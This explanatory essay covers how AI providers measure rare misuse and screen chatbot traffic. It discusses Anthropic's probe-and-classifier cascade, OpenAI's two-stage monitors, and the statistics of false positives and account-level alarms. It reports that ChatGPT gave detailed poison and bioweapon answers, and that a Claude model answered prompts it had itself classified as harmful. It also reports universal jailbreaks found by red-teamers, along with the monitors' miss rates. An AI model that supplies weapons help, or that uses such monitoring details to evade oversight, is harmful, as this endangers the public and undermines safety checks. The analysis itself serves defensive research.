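Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A provider can estimate the number of attackers in a similar way, using two separate methods of finding them.

Suppose a classifier leads to 60 confirmed attackers, tips from outside the company lead to 20, and 12 people are on both lists. The tips found 12 of the classifier's 60, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all attackers, there are 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 in total. The two lists contain 68 different people, so about 32 attackers would be on neither. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of people on both.

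This method estimates the number of hidden attackers without searching a billion accounts. But it assumes that being on one list makes an attacker neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. A careless attacker who types out his plan may also boast about it to a friend who calls the police. If there were another 100 attackers careful enough to escape both methods, the lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200. Using two classifiers trained on similar examples would make the estimate even worse, since they would tend to miss the same people.

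The method also requires the provider to recognise when two accounts belong to one person and to keep innocent people off the lists. If the classifier's list contained 60 innocent people as well as the 60 attackers, and the overlap stayed at 12, the estimate would double to 200. Chance also matters when there are only a handful of cases, since an overlap of one instead of two doubles the estimate. For serious attackers, there might be no overlap at all, in which case the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

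Of the three methods, a random audit weighted towards high scores seems the most trustworthy, mainly because the provider controls how it selects the accounts. Comparing lists takes less work but depends on an assumption the provider can't easily check.

### Small percentages depend on definitions

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental health problems. These users are not attackers, but the estimates show what happens when a company tries to measure something rare across hundreds of millions of people.

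The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appeared among about 0.07% of weekly users but in about 0.01% of messages. The figures differ because a user is counted after one message with these signs, while most of that user's messages are about other things. At the average of about 30 messages a week, the two figures would be consistent if each affected user sent about four such messages. Quoting the message figure as a share of people would understate the number of affected users by a factor of about seven.

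The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Signs of suicidal thinking and signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot each appeared among about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. OpenAI called the numbers rough and said the categories overlap, so adding the three groups would count some people more than once.

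A company has to define each category before it can produce such figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes written guides that define each kind of conversation. It warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. The suicide estimate, for example, covered "explicit indicators", and a definition that also included vague hints would count more people. If a looser definition of psychosis or mania raised the first estimate from 0.07% to 0.10%, it would add 240,000 people.

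If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one user in 10,000, it would add 80,000 people to the 560,000, which is tolerable for a rough estimate. The same error rate would add 100,000 people to a count of 100 attackers among a billion users.

The number of serious attackers depends heavily on how the term is defined. A definition may include or exclude someone who researched an attack for a month and lost interest, or someone who intends to carry out an attack but lacks the means. The number also depends on the period over which attackers are counted. If 100 users are preparing attacks in any given week, the total for the year is about 100 if they are the same users throughout, and about 5,200 if they are different users each week.

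### Hundreds of questions about poisons and pathogens

Even with a precise definition, it can be hard to decide whether a particular user meets it, as a case from 2025 shows. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that the chatbot had answered some of them in detail. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the Journal's investigation to 25 July 2026.

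Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that the Journal's sources were current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, and policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. They described instructions that a high school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons.

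OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and US law did not require it to. The company said it refers such queries to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. It also told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it might help people with little education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered that rating in the autumn, although employees were still finding problematic answers. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers. That concern suggests that OpenAI expected innocent people to send questions that looked like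 these.

The published accounts contain almost no information about the users, such as how many wanted to hurt someone, how many were students, novelists or scientists, and how many only wanted to see what the chatbot would say. Pearl thought the Journal strongly implied that these were real uses and not organised safety tests, but noted that the Journal had not fully explained how OpenAI detected them. CybersecAsia reports similar queries to other companies' chatbots and says it is unclear whether those came from malicious users or people testing the systems. It is also unclear whether "hundreds" means separate people or separate accounts, and how many others asked without OpenAI noticing. The period is uncertain too, since Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025 and The Decoder reports that they have continued since then.

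If OpenAI caught 500 out of 700 million users asking such questions, that is about one in 1.4 million. This share leaves out anyone who asked without being caught, and it doesn't show how many of the 500 were serious attackers. If one in 100 was, the group contained five, but it might equally have contained none or far more than five. The expert reviewers can't settle this, because they judged whether the answers were accurate and dangerous, and a curious teenager can receive the same dangerous answer as an attacker.

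Every method of estimating the base rate is limited by the difficulty of judging a user's intent from text. A reviewer who reads a question about a poison usually can't tell whether the user is a crime writer, a worried parent or a poisoner. More of the conversation can help, especially if the user names a target or mentions buying materials, but it can also mislead, because an attacker can claim to be a novelist and a real novelist may write in the voice of a killer. A second reviewer reads the same text, so agreement between the two doesn't show that they are right.

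Later events seldom show reliably whether a banned user was a serious attacker. A user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless, given up after the ban, or moved to another model. OpenAI's decision not to refer a case to the police doesn't prove the user was harmless either. ASIS International, a security association, describes a user who carried out an attack after OpenAI had banned them and judged that the case fell below its threshold for telling the police.

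A provider can at least report a range when reviewers can't classify every user. Suppose they examine 300 accounts like those in the Journal's story. They find five users with a stated plan and 95 with a convincing innocent explanation, and can't decide about the other 200. The number of attackers is then between five and 205. Reporting only five would count all 200 undecided users as innocent, while reporting 205 would count them all as attackers. The detector's precision on those accounts is between 2% and 68%, and rereading the same text is unlikely to narrow that range much.

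## Screening each exchange with classifiers

The software that makes the first check mostly classifies exchanges by their content rather than by the sender's intent. Even this simpler task is hard across billions of exchanges, because the software must use little enough computation to run on all of them and must rarely flag harmless text.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one such system, Anthropic's cascade of classifiers that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers.

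### A probe followed by a stronger classifier

The previous generation used one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's reply. The second classifier was not given the user's message, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in context. Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the message and the reply together. This roughly halved the rate at which paid testers found serious failures, but needed 50% more compute. Anthropic used the cascade to reduce the compute needed.

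The first stage is a linear probe. As Claude processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. It uses a running average of these scores so that one odd word doesn't cause the exchange to be flagged.

Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe gave the highest probability of harm, which let it classify a harmless opening as harmless.

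The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic made by training a copy of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for this job. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

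Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means the new system scores live traffic without affecting what users see. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged.

This error rate is acceptable in a first stage because mistakes there only use some extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager, whereas the older system might have turned the user away.

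The saving follows from a short formula. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share s of the traffic, then:

average cost = c₁ + s × c₂

An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model as its first stage. This model needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it from the first stage. Replacing the small model with a probe brings c₁ close to zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

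Together with newer models and more efficient software, the total reduction in compute was about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the designs tested. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, it was about 29-fold.

### Estimating false positives from the refusal rate

Nobody checked all the exchanges in that month to see which were innocent, but the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate. When nearly all exchanges are innocent, the share of all exchanges flagged is almost the same as the share of innocent ones flagged. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the system detects 90% of those, correct flags account for 0.00009 percentage points of the 0.05% refusal rate, and false flags account for the rest.

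The true false positive rate could be well below 0.05% if many of the flagged requests were in fact forbidden. If one exchange in 10,000 asked for help with a weapon, and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be correct. But many of those requests would presumably come from people who were curious or testing the model. Blocking them would be right under Anthropic's rules, but they would still be false positives in a search for serious attackers.

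In 1 billion exchanges, the probe would escalate 55 million, and the system would flag 500,000, or 0.05% of the total. If one exchange in 100 million is relevant to an attack, as in the example of auditing single exchanges, a billion exchanges contain about ten relevant ones. Even if the system flagged all ten, only one flag in 50,000 would point to an attacker.

Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its first system, a figure from a 2025 paper, which gives a fall of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that version, though even this comparison is imperfect because the two systems guarded different models at different times.

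### What the paid testers found

A provider can make any classifier refuse less by raising its threshold, so a low refusal rate is a good result only if the system still catches attacks. Anthropic tested whether its system did by paying people to try to defeat it, a practice called red-teaming. It gave them eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting the model to answer many questions it should refuse.

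Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question, based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer it obtained earned at least half as many marks as the unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
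|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. They found no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

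This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before it tested the two cascades. The evidence that the final system costs much less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harder to defeat.

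Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. Testers in the paid programme found none for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The vulnerability rate counts how often testers discovered a method that worked, so it also differs from a detection rate, which would be the share of harmful exchanges flagged. The closest figure to a detection rate comes from a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers wrote. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. At that threshold, the best version of the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. But these attacks were attempts to extract forbidden weapons information, and much of a real attacker's preparation may contain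 nothing forbidden.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its original first stage screened text by topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes the biology version. A fast classifier identifies text about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether that text falls into a forbidden category, such as help with weaponisation or detailed assistance with modifying a virus. The system checks users' messages, the model's replies and its calls to outside tools.

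In February 2026 OpenAI used the same design to screen for hacking when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The two sets of published results follow.

| Monitor | Stage | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | Reasoning model | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Hacking | Topic classifier | over 90% | not given |
| Hacking | Reasoning model, users' messages | 77.8% | 37.1% |
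| Hacking | Reasoning model, replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The topic classifiers' figures measure how well they identify subject matter. A precision of 73.7% means that about three in four flagged conversations were about biology, and nearly all of those would come from students, patients and scientists. This kind of filter removes requests for recipes and holiday plans, but sends almost everything a virologist writes to the second stage.

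OpenAI tested the reasoning models on deliberately difficult examples. Some were attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others involved material with both harmful and legitimate uses, and fell near the line between high and low risk. For the hacking monitor, cybersecurity experts labeled every example by hand. OpenAI said it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous exchanges. By contrast, it tested the hacking topic classifier on a sample meant to represent normal traffic, with labels generated by software.

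The precision figures can't be applied to real traffic, because precision depends on what share of the test examples were harmful, and OpenAI doesn't report that share. If 10% of the replies in the hacking test were harmful, a detection rate of 88.8% and a precision of 24.1% would mean the monitor wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. If 5% were harmful, it would have wrongly flagged about 15%. Ordinary harmless exchanges should be much easier to classify than those in the test, so the false-positive rate on real traffic is probably far lower, but these results don't show how much lower.

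For GPT-5.4, OpenAI kept the two stages for hacking but published no detection or precision figures for them. With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. In higher-risk uses, these can pause a reply while a second check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI reported that the whole system detected 94.8% of harmful biology cases and 80.6% of harmful hacking cases in a new test set, but did not report the system's precision. The set combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and artificial examples of behaviour too rare to collect.

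External tests of the hacking safeguards were less favourable. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers would not have. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

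More sensitive monitoring also burdens legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that safeguards on the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might interrupt legitimate work, including some that did not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

A cascade raises a final flag only when an exchange passes both stages. Its detection rate D and false positive rate F are therefore:

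D = d₁ × d₂

F = f₁ × f₂

Here d₁ and f₁ are the first stage's rates. The second stage's rates, d₂ and f₂, must be measured on the exchanges that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's trial, f₁ was about 5.5% and f₂ about 0.9%, for a product of about 0.05%.

Testing each stage separately on ordinary traffic and multiplying their false positive rates gives the cascade's rate only if the stages make their mistakes independently. Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 5% of innocent exchanges and the second, tested alone, wrongly flags 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the cascade wrongly flags 0.05%, or 500,000 in a billion exchanges. If the first stage wrongly flags everything that the second does, the cascade's false positive rate is 1%, which means 10 million false flags.

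Legitimate specialists are a likely source of shared mistakes. Suppose they write 2% of innocent exchanges, and both stages have trouble with them.

| Innocent exchanges | Share | First stage flags | Second stage flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From specialists | 2% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| From everyone else | 98% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.008% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1% | 0.49% |

The cascade's false positive rate is now almost ten times the product of its stages' rates, even though each stage's overall rate is unchanged. In a billion exchanges, the cascade would produce 4.9 million false flags, about 98% of them on specialists' work.

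The general formula, with both rates measured on all innocent exchanges, is:

F = f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two stages' false flags. The specialist example has a correlation of only about 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the false positive rate to 0.27%, more than five times the product.

Anthropic's results hint that the two stages' false flags overlap heavily. Its single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic. Its cascade of two classifiers refused 0.036%, although only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the errors had been independent, the first stage would have removed about nine-tenths of the second stage's false flags. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two systems used different underlying models, but it suggests that the first stage saved a lot of compute without preventing many refusals.

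Correlation has a different effect on missed attacks. In a strict cascade, an attack escapes if either stage misses it, so fewer attacks escape when both stages miss the same ones. If a system instead flags an exchange when either of two checks raises an alarm, an attack escapes only if both checks miss it, so fewer escape when the checks miss different attacks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 figures appear to show this second case. In biology, the monitor detected 87.7% of harmful prompts and 89.7% of harmful replies. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of cases. The overall detection rate was 94.8%, so they missed 5.2%, four times as many. In hacking, independent misses would leave about 5% of cases undetected, but 19.4% went undetected. This reading assumes that OpenAI counted a case as detected if either check flagged it, which fits the figures, though the company doesn't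 say so explicitly.

Providers try to make their safeguards fail in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains its classifiers separately from training its model to refuse dangerous biology requests, in order to "decorrelate" the two safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone.

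But they measured this agreement on attempted attacks, so it is weak evidence about whether the probe and the classifier wrongly flag the same innocent people. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Vetted access for specialists could reduce these false flags, but it would not help people the provider hasn't vetted.

### Proving that false positives are rare

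At a false positive rate of one in a million, a billion exchanges would still produce 1,000 false flags, against about ten relevant exchanges. To show with 95% confidence before release that its detector is at least this good, a provider would have to run it on 3 million innocent exchanges without a false flag, by the rule of three. If the detector flagged none of the roughly one million conversations in WildChat, the provider could claim only a rate below three in a million.

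The rule also assumes that the exchanges are independent. Suppose the 3 million came from 30,000 people who wrote 100 each. If false flags depend mainly on who is writing, the test is closer to one with 30,000 samples, and finding no false flags would support only an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the false-flag rate.

The sample must also resemble real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older pair of classifiers and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The error was harmless here because both systems refused less than expected, but an error of that size could as easily make a system refuse more.

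Labeling errors can also distort the measured false positive rate. If a test set of 3 million exchanges labeled innocent contains ten harmful ones by mistake, a perfect detector will flag all ten and appear to have a false positive rate of 3.3 in a million. Someone has to read every flagged exchange to find out whether the label or the detector was wrong. The provider also needs fresh exchanges for the final test, because a threshold chosen to avoid flagging one set of examples will look better on that set than on new ones.

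A detector's false positive rate is easier to bound after release. False positives are only some of the flags, so if a detector flags 1,000 of a billion exchanges, its false positive rate on that traffic is at most about one in a million. The provider can calculate this limit without labeling any exchanges. A shadow deployment gives the same information before the detector affects anyone.

A provider can't measure a detector's detection rate from live traffic, so it has to test the detector on known attacks, which mostly come from red-teamers or software. It could therefore verify the false positive rate thoroughly and still have only a poor estimate of the detection rate.

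An average false positive rate can also obscure errors concentrated in one group of users. If specialists write 1% of exchanges, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of theirs and none of anyone else's, the overall false positive rate is 0.05%. A specialist who has 30 exchanges a week would then have about a 79% chance of at least one false flag that week, assuming the errors are random within the group. Measuring the rate separately for biologists and security testers would reveal this, but the provider would first have to identify them.

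### An independent comparison

Most of the figures above come from the companies that built the systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports an outside comparison that researchers at CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, ran in early 2025. They used their benchmark, BELLS, to test five products sold or released specifically to screen messages to chatbots. They also tested general models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, by simply asking them to classify each message as harmful or benign.

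The test used 990 plainly worded messages, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. The general models did better overall than the specialised products. Two of the products detected none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons and hacking. Some products seemed to respond to the style of a jailbreak instead of the request inside it, and flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was written as a jailbreak.

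The researchers concluded that detecting misuse requires a model that understands the text. That fits with Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of language models in their second stages. The comparison can't be used to rank those systems, though, because the researchers had no access to providers' internal monitors and the models they tested are now old.

They also found that a model could recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classifications and behaviour disagreed on about 30% of prompts, including both requests it classified as harmful but answered and requests it classified as harmless but refused. This is a reason to run a detector separately from the model's own decision to refuse. But a reader commenting on the study objected that using a model to monitor itself would roughly double the compute, which matters a great deal when every query needs checking. A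 cascade partly addresses that objection by running the more compute-intensive model on only a small share of traffic.

The harmless messages were too easy, which is a more serious weakness for the base-rate problem. The BELLS score measures false positives only on plainly worded, clearly benign messages. It excludes borderline messages and harmless requests written as jailbreaks because the right answer was ambiguous. That makes the score cleaner but removes the cases most like those of a virologist or a novelist. The test also had only 330 benign messages, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 0.9%, enough for 9 million false flags in a billion harmless exchanges.

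The score gives half its weight to detecting harmful messages and half to avoiding false positives. If it counts each percentage point equally, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate scores 99%. One with a 95% detection rate and a 0.01% false positive rate scores about 97.5%. In a billion exchanges, the higher-scoring detector would raise about 10 million false flags and the other about 100,000.

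## Combining evidence across an account's history

If a classifier's false flags were random, hardly any innocent user would get more than one or two, while someone who spent weeks preparing an attack might get many. A provider can use that difference by judging each account's whole history.

### Why one flag is too few

The simplest rule would be to suspect anyone with at least one flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each innocent exchange with probability f, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all n of a user's exchanges pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false flag is:

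1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's cascade flagged real traffic, this chance is 0.5% for a user with 10 exchanges, 9.5% for 200, 39% for 1,000 and 92% for 5,000. The rule mostly picks out people who use the model a lot. Among a billion innocent users with 200 exchanges each, it would pick out about 95 million.

Requiring more flags helps, but a fixed number still penalises heavy users. Someone with 5,000 innocent exchanges has an 11% chance of five or more false flags. A fairer rule must also account for the exchanges the classifier did not flag.

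### Adding up the evidence

Likelihood ratios can combine the evidence from an account's exchanges. Suppose the classifier flags 0.05% of an innocent user's exchanges and only 10% of a serious attacker's, because much of what an attacker types is ordinary. A flagged exchange then multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 0.10 ÷ 0.0005, or 200, and an unflagged one multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.9995, or about 0.9.

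If the exchanges are independent, the provider can multiply all these ratios together. In practice it is easier to add their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, and that of 0.9 is about −0.105, so:

score = 5.3 × flagged exchanges − 0.105 × unflagged exchanges

About 50 unflagged exchanges offset the effect of one flag on an account's score. With 100 attackers among a billion users, the odds that a given user is an attacker start at 1 to 10 million, and a score of 16.1 (the natural logarithm of 10 million) raises those odds to even.

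A user with five flags in 200 exchanges scores only 6.0, which leaves the odds that the user is an attacker at about 1 to 24,000. The odds are this low because an attacker would typically have about 20 flags by then. With seven flags the odds rise to 2 to 1, and with eight they are more than 400 to 1.

The same sum can include other evidence, such as a named target or a mention of buying materials. Each item needs its own likelihood ratio, which is hard to estimate because so few attackers are known.

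### When to raise an alarm

Exchanges arrive one at a time, and a provider would rather not wait for 200 of them. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this kind of problem, the sequential probability ratio test. The provider updates the score after every exchange. It raises an alarm if the score reaches an upper line, clears the user if the score falls to a lower line, and otherwise keeps watching. Wald's approximate formulas for the two lines are:

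upper line = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)

lower line = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

α is the chance of raising an alarm on an innocent user, and β is the chance of clearing an attacker. If the provider accepts an α of 1 in 10 million and a β of 5%, the alarm line is at 16.1 and the clearing line is at −3.0. Three flags add up to 15.9, so an alarm takes at least four. An attacker would typically trigger it after about 40 exchanges. The test would clear most innocent users after their first 29 exchanges, and would raise an alarm on at most about 100 of a billion innocent users.

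Lowering α requires little extra evidence. Making false alarms 200 times rarer raises the upper line by 5.3, the value of one more flag. A low β means a longer wait before clearing anyone, because an attacker has a nearly 5% chance of getting through 29 exchanges without a flag.

Clearing people is the weak point of the test, because a user it clears in January may start planning an attack in June. Continuing to add to the score wouldn't solve this, because a year of 1,500 harmless exchanges would lower it by about 157, and bringing it back to zero would take 30 flags.

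The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, stops the score from falling below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + value of the latest exchange)

The provider raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. A long innocent history does not offset later suspicious exchanges, so the test responds to a recent change in behaviour. An attacker with 10% of exchanges flagged would again take about 40 exchanges to reach a threshold of 16.1, counted from the start of the preparation.

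CUSUM keeps monitoring every user indefinitely, so every innocent user would eventually trigger it by chance. With a threshold of h, this takes at least eʰ exchanges on average. For h = 16.1, that is about 10 million exchanges, or more than 6,000 years for someone who has 30 a week. But a billion such users have 30 billion exchanges a week, so this lower bound allows up to about 3,000 false alarms a week, though the actual number in this example would be about 40.

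Both tests assume that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. Someone writing a thriller might get five flags in an afternoon from a single scene. The tests would multiply the odds by 200 five times, for a total factor of 320 billion, although the five flags are hardly better evidence than one. A provider can reduce this error by counting flagged conversations or flagged days instead of exchanges, but alarms would then come later.

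### Five flags among a billion users

To illustrate the effect of aggregation with a simple count, suppose each of the billion users has 200 exchanges, the classifier has the same error rates as before, and the provider selects every account with five or more flags.

The 100 attackers average 20 flags each. Each has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of having fewer than five, so the five-flag rule almost certainly catches them all. Innocent users average 0.1 flags, and each has a 1 in 14 million chance of reaching five, so the rule also catches about 73 of them.

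Precision is then about 58%. In the earlier example, screening each user once gave one attacker in 11,000 flags. The provider could raise precision further by requiring seven flags, because nearly all of the 73 innocent users would have exactly five.

This result depends on every innocent user having the same false positive rate. Suppose instead that 1 million of the billion users are legitimate specialists, and the classifier flags 5% of their exchanges. They average ten flags each, so about 97% of them, or roughly 974,000 people, cross the threshold. Precision falls to about one in 10,000, which removes almost all the benefit of looking at 200 exchanges.

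Adding the specialists increases the number of innocent people selected about 13,000-fold. The provider might not expect this, because the average false positive rate per exchange rises only from 0.050% to 0.055%.

A higher threshold reduces the number of specialists, but it also loses attackers.

| Flags required | Attackers selected | Specialists selected | Other innocent users selected |
|---|---|---|---|
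| 5 | 100 | 974,000 | 73 |
| 8 | 100 | 787,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 91 | 78,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 53 | 2,700 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 26 | 0 |

The sequential tests have the same problem. They give each flag a weight of 200 to 1, but an attacker's exchange is only twice as likely to be flagged as a specialist's. With these weights, the score tends to rise for anyone whose exchanges the classifier flags more than about 2% of the time. A specialist with a 5% flag rate would set off the CUSUM alarm after roughly 100 exchanges.

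Collecting more exchanges would help if all specialists had a flag rate of 5%. After 2,000 exchanges, a specialist would have about 100 flags and an attacker about 200, with little overlap. But some virologists presumably work on more alarming subjects than others, and one whose rate is 10% will look like an attacker however many exchanges are collected. Such lasting differences between innocent users are the main limit on aggregation, because they don't average out as random errors do.

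The million specialists and their 5% rate are illustrative, but even with only 10,000 specialists, the five-flag rule would select about 9,700 of them along with the 100 attackers.

Collecting more of the same flags can't solve this problem, so the provider needs a different comparison. It could compare a virologist's account with other virologists' accounts, if it could identify them. It could also compare an account with its own past. A virologist with a steady 5% flag rate would then cause no alarm, but one who started a new project might. This method would also miss an attacker who had only ever used the account for the attack.

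### Safety identifiers

A provider has to know which exchanges belong to a user before it can combine evidence from them. This is hardest when people use a model through a developer's app.

OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, though this is optional. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each end user, usually a scrambled version of an email address or internal account name, so OpenAI can group each user's requests without learning who the user is.

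Developers have a good reason to use identifiers for their end users. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation. With identifiers, it can block a single end user instead. It can also delay a suspicious user's reply while it runs further checks, which is a much milder response to a possible false flag. OpenAI says these restrictions currently apply to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

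An organisation is also the extreme case of a heavy user. An app whose 10,000 customers each have 30 exchanges a week would get about 150 false flags a week at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. OpenAI doesn't say how many high-risk requests count as "repeatedly", but any fixed number would affect large developers more than small ones.

The identifiers are only as reliable as the developer's records. They don't carry over between OpenAI's programming interfaces or between sessions, so a developer has to send the same identifier each time to keep each person's history together. OpenAI also relies on developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to undo.

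### Looking for patterns without keeping the text

Judging an account by its history normally requires storing that history. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, which can include prompts, replies and classifier results. But it leaves customer content out of those logs for business customers approved for zero data retention.

OpenAI's older safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each exchange separately. OpenAI considers this inadequate because harmful intent may become clear only over several exchanges, and attackers may probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the company's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an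 attempted cyberattack.

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, is meant to find such patterns without letting OpenAI staff read the text. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full details. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the content.

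OpenAI began the rollout in September, but by late November only a small group of companies had access, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers to one. The August announcement gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so it doesn't show how well the system distinguishes attackers from specialists.

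Private Safety Processing could make it harder for OpenAI's own staff to tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning a poisoning. Either could trigger an alert marked "biology, severe", and only the customer can see the conversation that would help to distinguish them. A customer such as a hospital or bank can investigate the alert. A customer who was the attacker would have no reason to cooperate, though OpenAI could still act on repeated alerts.

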